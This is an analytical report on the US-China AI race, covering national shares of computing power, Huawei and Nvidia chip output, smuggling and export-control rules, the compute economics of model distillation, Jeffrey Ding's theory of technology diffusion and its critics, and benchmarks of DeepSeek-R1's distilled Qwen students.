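Epoch AI's summary page *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent estimate of national shares, based on customs records. It puts about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

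| Source | What it counts | United States | China | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 times |
| RAND | Total compute capacity, early 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 times |
| Epoch AI | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7.2 times |

The three sources count different things, so the rising ratio in the last column does not prove that the gap is growing. A change within Epoch AI's data is better evidence. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same analysis, puts the US share of computing power added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because its companies rely more on weaker chips.

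Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on each chip's rated processing speed. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

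New production is more lopsided than the existing stock. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be about a quarter of Nvidia's by number and less than 4% by computing power. The practical gap is probably larger, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but returned to Nvidia's when it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

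Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

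China's supply of AI chips could improve by the end of the decade. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Where Anthropic's figures come from

Anthropic's policy paper says that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. These figures match those in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire holds a particularly strong version of the computing-power view. He believes that China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the American edge in AI rests on computing power alone.

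McGuire worked out two cases, and Anthropic quotes the one that favours Huawei. That case assumes Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice his median assumptions. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic presents the higher figures as a plain forecast, which makes the American advantage look smaller than McGuire expected.

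Later evidence supported the high case more than McGuire had expected. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire had described as double Huawei's production targets. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases, and the corresponding computing share is just under Anthropic's 4%. The 2% figure for 2027 is harder to reach because Huawei would need more memory than Chinese factories are likely to supply.

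The comparison also leaves out other companies. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, as do Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon in China, so the ratio between Huawei and Nvidia does not show the ratio between China and the United States.

Anthropic also writes that the US would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. It attributes this figure to "one study" without giving the study's name or method. The nearest comparable estimate is from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the US would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would if no chips were exported or smuggled there. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

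IFP counts one year's production, while Anthropic seems to mean all the computing power each side can use. An 11-fold advantage is plausible on that reading, because the ratio of existing stocks is about 7 to 1 and new production at 21 to 1 or more would gradually raise it. But the figure is a conditional forecast, and readers can't check it from Anthropic's text.

### How chips and chip time do move

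Chips can't be obtained through an API, but they can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Nvidia's production in 2026 alone is more than ten times that total.

Trade records and other data point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each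 H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power, that is enough for a million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range.

A company can also leave the chips abroad and rent time on them. According to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was legal when Anthropic wrote its paper in May 2026, because US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

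The Commerce Department changed the law on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that a licence is now required for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Sellers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the US. The department cited the risk that buyers in those five countries would divert chips.

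In January 2026, however, the same department began to consider licences for sales of the H200 to China. IFP (2026) calculates that the January rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Beijing was reluctant to accept them. Graylin reports that Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to buy H200s, and cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any.

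### Whether answers are borrowed computing power

Distillation arguably does transfer computing power, because the teacher model runs on the provider's chips. Each answer a rival buys is work that its own chips didn't have to do, so 16 million exchanges might transfer a large amount of American computing power. That amount is easy to estimate.

Take the upper end of Lambert's range for the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, 400 billion tokens. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight that it uses for that token. Suppose the teacher is the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. With $N$ active parameters and $T$ tokens, the work comes to

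$$2NT = 2 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train R1, so generating the answers took less than 1% as much computation. US developers don't publish the size of their models, and a larger teacher model uses more computation per token. The last column uses Epoch AI's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

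| Teacher's active parameters | Operations for 400 billion tokens | Compared with training R1 | Compared with training o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 3 × 10²² | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 200 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 20% | 2% |

The estimate leaves out some of the computation, such as relating each token in a long text to all the earlier ones. Hidden reasoning could matter more. In the sample bill in OpenAI's customer guide, the model produced about seven tokens for each one the customer could read. At that rate, a teacher model with a trillion active parameters would have used more computation than training R1 did. But this is an extreme case, because much of the 400 billion tokens was probably files the customers sent in rather than text the model wrote.

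Even the extreme case requires few chips compared with a country's total stock. An H100 is rated at about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If it runs at a tenth of that speed while generating text, nine H100s could do the work in the table's top row in a year, and fewer than 2,000 could do the extreme case in the same time. China has the equivalent of about 2 million H100s.

A rival could therefore spare the chips to generate 400 billion tokens, but it buys them because it doesn't have a model that writes such good ones. The tokens are valuable because of the computing the provider did earlier to train the teacher and, above all, to work out how to train it. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, such as testing whether a new algorithm still works at a larger scale. A student's developer can skip some of those experiments, along with much of the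 trial and error through which the teacher learned to solve hard problems.

In Heim's terms, the rival is buying finished parts from a better-equipped factory. This frees some of its own machines for other work but doesn't give it more machines. It also doesn't replace all of the rival's own computing. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

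### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay close to them. That ratio is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

To keep up, the poorer company has to find savings that the richer one can't match, and better algorithms don't obviously provide them. A shortage of chips encourages economical designs, and DeepSeek has produced several, but the richer company can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Ideas also spread in both directions. Leading companies read their rivals' papers, and a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with few public details to go on.

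Answers from a stronger model mainly help the company that is behind. Epoch AI describes the evidence on how much they help as patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of similar size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The savings can be far greater on a narrow set of mathematics problems.

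Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power but doesn't close it. If distillation made each chip as useful for training as three to five chips, a tenfold disadvantage would become a two- to threefold one, which is much easier to manage.

The gain could shrink, because developers may keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A student model also usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task, and its developer has to supply the chips for that. The saving also applies mainly to training. Distillation can produce smaller models that need fewer chips to run, but the number of users a country can serve still depends on how many chips it has.

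### Whether cheap copies could cut American chip budgets

Distillation could still reduce the American stock indirectly, if cheap rival models took revenue that would have paid for chips.

Graylin reports that Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year 2026 performed within a few per cent of the leading US models and cost about a tenth as much through an API. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models, were Chinese. Epoch AI warns that such rankings mislead, since most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. But American customers do sometimes choose cheaper Chinese models. For example, the US coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

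Chinese developers earn far less revenue than these rankings might suggest. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that the two American companies had kept growing at more than 100% a year well after their revenues passed several billion dollars.

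Those revenue figures could understate the sales that American companies have lost. A customer who spends $1 on a Chinese model might otherwise have spent $10 on an American one that costs ten times as much, and a company that downloads an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing. But many customers would buy much less at American prices, and some of the Chinese firms' revenue comes from inside China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell their models. Distillation is also only one reason Chinese models are cheap, and no published figure shows how many sales US developers have lost because of distillation alone.

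Lost sales need not mean fewer chips, because AI customers currently pay for only a small share of them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the whole generative-AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Investors supply some of the difference. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* shows that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent two to three times their revenue, with more than half of that spending going to computing.

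Large technology companies pay for much of the rest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they can draw on profits from advertising, software and cloud services. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that the first four planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years.

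Some of these companies may profit from Chinese models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. When a customer abroad switches from Claude to a Chinese model running in an American company's data centre, Anthropic loses a sale, but the data centre's owner still has a reason to buy chips.

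The greater danger to chip budgets is that investors, who are paying for chips years before the revenue arrives, might stop if they came to believe that cheap copies would hold prices down for good. R1 raised this fear in the stock market in January 2025. Yet Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI that year, and the four companies plan to spend an average of twice that each in 2026. So far there is no sign that cheap Chinese models have reduced American chip purchases, although nobody knows what US companies would have bought without those models.

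### A narrower gap despite tighter controls

Graylin's main objection to the computing-power view is that the American lead shrank while Washington restricted more and more chips. Estimates once put American models 12 to 14 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he now puts the gap at two to three months. If chips determined who had the best models, one would expect the gap to have grown.

But a ban on selling chips to a country doesn't immediately leave it short of them. Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign memory, and smugglers brought in perhaps a third of China's computing power. Heim adds that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei through a Chinese front company, in breach of US rules. He estimates that together they have the computing power of about a million H100s. Epoch AI guesses that the overall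 difference in computing power has hardly changed over the years, and that this is why the gap in capability has stayed roughly constant. On this account, the controls have so far mostly stopped China from catching up.

The next two or three years will be a better test, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out while American companies build data centres of record size. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in that time. Tang Jie, whom it describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

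Graylin is right that America's advantage in chips has helped it less than the size of that advantage suggests, since about seven times the computing power has kept American models only months ahead. He concludes that once capable models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage passes to the country that uses AI most effectively across its economy. Heim wants to keep the chip controls that Graylin would narrow, but he too says that America's real protection is its capacity to deploy AI at scale.

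## The view that economy-wide adoption is the lead

Jeffrey Ding, of George Washington University, has a detailed theory of why wide use of a technology should matter more than inventing it. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), he asked why some rich countries pull ahead of others after a technological revolution. He concluded that the winners had spread the new technology through more of their economy than their rivals had, and that who had introduced it mattered much less. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, develops the same theory and applies it to the United States, China and AI.

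### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Economists often divide the life of a technology into three stages: invention, when someone first makes it work; innovation, when someone turns it into a product or process worth paying for; and diffusion, when other people and firms adopt it. Ding combines the first two stages. His "innovation" runs from the laboratory to the first viable commercial application, and the subtitle of his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) uses "invention" for the same span.

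He also uses "diffusion" narrowly, to mean the successful use of a technology spreading within one country's economy rather than between countries. A firm that installs new software and gets nothing from it doesn't count. Distillation moves a capability from one country to another, and diffusion in Ding's sense starts after that.

Each stage has a matching national ability. In his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) defined innovation capacity as the ability to generate breakthroughs that are new to the world. He called its counterpart, adoption capacity, "diffusion capacity."

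A country that is good at developing a technology is often good at adopting it too. The pioneer has a head start in using the technology, and other countries may struggle to adopt it without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed it. In the early days of electricity, countries with leading electrical firms found it easier to adopt electric power on a large scale, partly because engineers' practical knowledge passed back and forth between those firms and university laboratories. Anthropic's argument that better models will drive adoption fits this pattern. Ding accepts the pattern but argues that countries are sometimes better at one than the other, and that their ability to adopt technology is then the better guide to their long-run growth.

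Ding cites two statistical studies in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), which he presented to a congressional commission on China. One found that later changes in productivity were more closely related to activities that spread information about new products and processes than to research spending and patenting rates. The other estimated that 93% of productivity growth in the rich countries of the OECD came from knowledge that originated abroad. That estimate probably applies less well to the United States than to the group as a whole, since most OECD members are small and produce little of the world's research.

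### What makes a technology general-purpose

Most inventions don't change the ranking of great powers, however widely people adopt them. The theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity. Ding defines them by three traits taken from economic historians.

A general-purpose technology has great scope for continual improvement. It is also pervasive, meaning that it has many different uses and many industries use it. Nearly every industry uses screws, but they are not pervasive in this sense because their only use is to fasten things together. A general-purpose technology also has strong complementarities, meaning that most of the benefit comes from other changes people make in response to it.

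Factory electrification illustrates the last trait. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their plants around the change. Firms also needed workers with new skills, and utilities needed steam turbines to generate power centrally. Because these changes took time, electricity gave factory productivity its major boost only in the 1920s, although manufacturers had first used dynamos in the 1870s.

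In a podcast for the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said AI differs from electric vehicles and quantum technology because essentially every sector of the economy could use it.

### Capturing a new industry or spreading a technology

Ding argues mainly against the leading-sector account, the standard explanation among scholars of international relations, in which a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. The usual list runs from cotton textiles to railways and iron, then to steel, chemicals and electricity, and finally to cars. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the idea as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

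The reasoning resembles the life cycle of a single product. A firm introduces a new product, sells it at home and then exports it, earning high profits until foreign firms learn to make it and compete those profits away. If one country's firms dominate a whole industry while it grows rapidly, that country earns most of the early profits.

Ding expects the largest gains to come after the technology has become ordinary. Two scholars compared the leading-sector account to banknotes scattered on the ground, where people pick up the large notes first. Ding borrows this image but writes that general-purpose technologies are more like seeds, which yield nothing until they have had time to grow.

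| | Leading-sector account | General-purpose-technology account |
|---|---|---|
| When the largest gains come | Early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Decades later, after many industries have reorganised |
| How a country gets ahead | It keeps a near-monopoly on innovation | It spreads the technology through its own economy faster than its rivals do |
| How widely growth spreads | Through a few new industries | Through most of the economy |
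| Institutions that matter most | Those that produce outstanding scientists and research for the new industry | Those that train large numbers of competent engineers |

Both accounts list electricity, but they differ on other technologies. Cotton textiles and cars were huge new industries without general-purpose uses. The machine tool industry, which made equipment for cutting and shaping metal parts, was neither new nor large in the mid-nineteenth century, yet manufacturers of many kinds of goods came to depend on it.

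Drezner now partly accepts this view. In a review of Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), he agreed that scholars had focused too much on leading sectors.

### A broad base of engineers

Rich countries differ in how well they spread a technology, and Ding explains the difference mainly by their "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that give many people the engineering skills a particular technology requires. Many people need these skills because somebody has to adapt a new machine to each factory, keep it running and update it, and a few inventors can't do that for a whole economy.

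The most important step is usually creating an engineering discipline, which turns scattered know-how into something colleges can teach. Mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering each grew up around a new technology, as computer science did around computers. A large body of trained engineers also connects research with industry by carrying discoveries into workshops and bringing practical problems back to researchers. Ding writes that the great powers are competing over who can best connect their Silicon Valleys with their Detroits and Iowa Citys.

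The form of training has changed a good deal since the first industrial revolution, when British mechanics went to evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. Programmers now take university degrees. Ding also treats training as an indicator of related institutions, such as the bodies that set industrial standards.

Ding considers two other explanations. One is that foreign threats push governments to build the institutions that new technology needs. He replies that institutions often survive enormous shocks unchanged. Germany's vocational training system, for example, lasted through two world wars and several changes of regime. And a threat may explain why a government acts, but not why it picks the right reform. The other theory divides rich economies into liberal ones, where workers learn general skills, and coordinated ones, where firms train them for a particular industry. General skills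 should help a technology move between industries, but close cooperation between firms should help too, so the theory doesn't clearly predict which type of economy will do better.

### Britain, the United States and Japan

For each industrial revolution, Ding compares the timing, source and breadth of growth with what the two accounts predict.

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argued that Britain outpaced France and the Netherlands in the First Industrial Revolution because British firms gradually adopted better ironworking and iron machinery throughout the economy. This change was less conspicuous than the rise of cotton, the obvious candidate for a leading sector because the industry was new and grew very fast. British firms could adopt these improvements because Britain had many mechanics. France also had access to new machines, but it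 had too few people with British mechanical skills to make full use of them.

His best evidence is the second industrial revolution, because the leading countries innovated at nearly the same time. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, their first electric trams between 1887 and 1896, and their first modern (three-phase) power systems between 1891 and 1899. But their use of electricity diverged. In 1887 the United States had almost three times as much incandescent lighting as Germany, which was second. By 1900 it had ten times as many miles of electric tramway, and by 1913 more than twice the capacity to generate alternating current. These are national totals, which tend to be higher for larger countries, but in 1900 the United States had only about a third more people than Germany.

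Chemicals are the harder case for Ding, since Germany dominated the most advanced part of that industry. It had the best chemists and by 1914 made 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. He answers that before the First World War, chemical methods had not spread far enough beyond dyes to affect the balance of industrial power. When they did spread, the United States gained most, because its universities had been the first to establish chemical engineering as a discipline. Ding also credits much of America's rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which manufacturers used to mass-produce many kinds of goods.

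The two theories predict different outcomes for Japan. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and other important parts of the computer age, and from 1960 to 1990 Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's. On the leading-sector account, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, its productivity stopped catching up in the 1990s, while American firms, including those in services, computerised faster. Ding links the difference to American universities having trained far more people in software skills.

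The book also tests that link statistically in a larger group of countries, using software-engineering education and computerisation. This matters because the historical argument depends on three revolutions and a handful of countries, and Ding already knew how each revolution had turned out. The electricity figures are hard for a leading-sector theorist to explain. The evidence that training caused the difference is weaker, since the United States also had a very large domestic market and plenty of capital.

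### The Soviet Union's diffusion deficit

A country can lead in innovation and still fall behind if its capacity to adopt new technology is weak. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit", and argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) that analysts make systematic mistakes when they overlook it. His historical example, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970.

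Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Many observers expected it to lead the world in technology. Yet a comparison of several countries across nine technologies ranked it first at pioneering innovations and last at getting them into general use. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency found no major Soviet industry whose average technology matched that of the United States or Western Europe. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

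The Soviet case shows that research spending and doctorates can be misleading indicators. It is less useful for isolating the cause, because central planning gave managers little reason to adopt better methods and also harmed the economy in other ways.

Ding believes China has a diffusion deficit today. If so, China is less likely to sustain its rise than its patents and research papers suggest.

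### Politics, population and the problem of hindsight

Drezner first objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides policy now. Historians can see that electricity was a general-purpose technology, but a government has to choose which technology to prepare for before it knows which will matter most. If green energy turns out to spread more widely than AI, a country that trained AI engineers will have prepared for the wrong technology. The choice is even harder if decades pass between a technology's arrival and its effects, because a rising power may have secured its advantage long before anyone notices, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

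Ding replied that researchers can make useful early estimates, for example by counting how many different classes of patent mention words associated with a technology, because a general-purpose technology should appear almost everywhere. He answered the concern about short-sighted politicians by citing the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law on semiconductors and research, as long-term investments that Congress did approve, though the government still has to carry them out fully. More broadly, he said that he had set out to explain how technology affects the rise of great powers, and that acting on the explanation is the politicians' job. The patent method answers part of the objection, since it can identify a likely general-purpose technology, but it can't show when the gains will come or which skills the technology will need.

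Drezner also says the book leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates losers, and they resist. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, similarly note that governments sometimes block technologies on purpose, and cite the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy. They also ask Ding to say in advance which kinds of training work, since otherwise he risks calling a training system good simply because the technology spread.

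Ding conceded much of this. He did not specify what makes training effective, except to say that effective training widens and systematises the relevant knowledge. He suggested that decentralised systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. He also pointed out that adoption has few political champions because its benefits are spread thinly over the whole economy, while support for a leading industry benefits a small group that will lobby for it.

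David Kang, of the University of Southern California, disputes the Japanese case. He thinks Japan could never have caught up because it had about a third of America's population, and that its later stagnation (growth of just under 1% a year between 1990 and 2019) came more from political and cultural complacency than from slow computerisation. China has four times America's population, so it can match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Kang adds that, by Ding's own account, 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 came from higher productivity, which suggests that China is quite capable of absorbing technology.

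Kang's American population figure, 350 million, is too high for the 1990s, and Ding's "about half" is closer. Ding's main reply is that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. He writes that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%, while China's total output is now around 65% and its efficiency is much further behind.

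The two Japanese figures don't fit together, though. With half of America's population and 85% of its output per person, Japan would have produced about 42% of American output. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong, while the 85% adjusts for prices. So whether China's economy is relatively smaller than Japan's was at its peak depends on the conversion method. Ding's point about efficiency is better supported. With 65% of American output and four times the population, China produces about 16% as much per person.

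Japan's smaller population can explain why its economy stayed smaller than America's, but not why its productivity stopped catching up. The complacency Kang describes might explain that, and slow computerisation could have been one of its symptoms.

Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully. A government can more easily count the firms that have bought a system than find out whether the system works or whether anyone maintains it. Seow retells a Russian story in which craftsmen try to outdo a tiny mechanical flea from England by fitting it with horseshoes, after which it can no longer dance. Ding agreed that the question matters. It bears on his own definition because he is interested in successful use, and statistics on AI adoption usually count use whether or not it succeeds.

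### What the theory implies for copying a model

Ding wrote in his *Asia Policy* reply that the United States is well placed to win the contest over AI adoption, but that its policymakers are "fixated" on stopping advanced innovations from reaching China. He recommended that they at least avoid turning away Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers. In his testimony, he also asked for more support for community colleges and for centres that help small businesses apply AI.

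On the leading-sector account, a lead lasts only as long as the innovator keeps its monopoly, so imitation ends the lead. Ding places the decisive competition after the copying. He assumes that firms in advanced countries will quickly copy or license important innovations, even in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strongest.

On this view, a rival that distils a frontier model has acquired the less decisive part of the lead, especially if adoption is slow. Electricity took about fifty years to transform factories. If AI took as long, a six-month lead in models would be 1% of that time, and a rival would gain little by eliminating it through copying.

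In 2023 Ding told the Senate committee, repeating an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that China trailed in large language models by years rather than months. By 2026 most estimates put the gap at months. Chinese developers caught up faster than he expected, which supports his own assumption that capable imitators can catch up quickly, although nobody has established how much of their progress came from distillation.

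But the theory also supports the more worrying conclusion that a country with high adoption capacity and mediocre models has the most to gain from copying. Such a country can put a better model to work in many places at once. Countries that start late can also sometimes adopt a technology faster than the pioneer, an effect economists call the advantages of backwardness.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two parts of a lead interact. Let $a$ be the share of an economy that uses AI well. Let $m_c$ be the gain in output that a copied model brings wherever firms use it, and $m_o$ the gain from the best model the country could have built without copying. Copying then adds

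$$a\,(m_c - m_o)$$

to national output. Suppose the copied model raises output by 10% where firms use it and the home-grown one by 8%. If a tenth of the economy uses AI well, copying adds 0.2% to national output. If half of it does, copying adds 1%. The numbers are invented, but they show that adoption capacity and copying multiply each other. They also show that copying adds nothing if the country's own model is already good enough for the work.

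Ding's reassurance about leaks depends on his judgement that China is poor at adoption, which would limit the economic value Chinese firms get from copied models. If that judgement is wrong, his theory implies that distillation is more important.

Past adopters could also usually buy the technology. A French manufacturer could get hold of a British machine, even if nobody nearby could repair it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models in China, so a distilled model may give Chinese firms something they couldn't have bought. This applies less to tasks that Chinese developers' models could already do well without distilled data.

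Wei and Solingen raise two questions relevant to copying that Ding's reply doesn't address. The first is whether a country that depends on foreign platforms and standards can spread a technology freely. A developer that relies on distillation is dependent in this way, but the firms that use its models are less exposed. If they have the weights, the model will keep working after the American provider closes the developer's accounts.

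They also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers so quickly and might drive its own spread. Unlike a steam engine, an AI model can write the software that connects it to a company's records and show employees how to use it. If models can do much of the work of Ding's competent engineers, a rival that copies a model also gets some of the skill infrastructure. Ding's theory doesn't account for this possibility, since in all his historical cases the skills had to come from people.

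### Growth and other kinds of power

Ding told the Senate committee that his argument concerns economic competition, meaning a country's ability to exploit new technology and grow faster than its rivals over the long run. It has "less bearing" on military power, control of supply chains and international prestige, where it may be right to prioritize innovation. People who cite him against export controls or distillation rules can easily miss this limit.

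Adoption still matters to armed forces. An army may be the first to field an advanced weapon and then take years to equip and train most of its units. But some capabilities are useful with hardly any adoption. A single government agency could use a model like Claude Mythos Preview to attack another country's software, even if most businesses in its own country had never adopted AI.

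## How much capability distillation transfers

How much distillation damages a lead depends on how much of the teacher model's ability the student model keeps. If the student keeps nearly all of it, a country can hardly stay ahead in models while its companies sell access to them, but if it keeps only a few skills, distillation is closer to a way to get cheaper training data. In experiments, the amount kept varies greatly with the skill, the size of the student and how much of the teacher's reasoning the student trains on.

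### What Qwen models kept of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek ran the best-documented test, using its own model, R1. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family to imitate them. DeepSeek gave these models no reinforcement learning, so their scores show what imitation achieves by itself.

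Three tests are especially informative. AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, and MATH is a broader and easier set of competition problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA, so the last column shows only the points above that.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | Share of R1's AIME score | Share of R1's GPQA score above guessing |
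|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 91% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 36% | 19% |

The students lost least on MATH, partly because the test is easy for them. R1 scores close to 100%, and the 7-billion-parameter student was built from a Qwen model already specialised in mathematics. AIME problems need longer solutions, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 5-step solution 95% of the time and a 20-step solution 82% of the time. At 95% per step, those figures fall to 77% and 36%. Real models can correct earlier steps, but the arithmetic shows why a slightly less reliable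 student can do well on short problems and badly on long ones.

GPQA also requires scientific facts, which a model mostly learns in pre-training and has to store in its weights. A small model has less room for them, and 800,000 worked examples can't supply everything it missed. Consistent with this, the largest Llama student, with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but outscored it on GPQA with 65.2%.

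The 32-billion-parameter student is also much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total, about twenty times as many. R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the two models can seem closer in size than they are.

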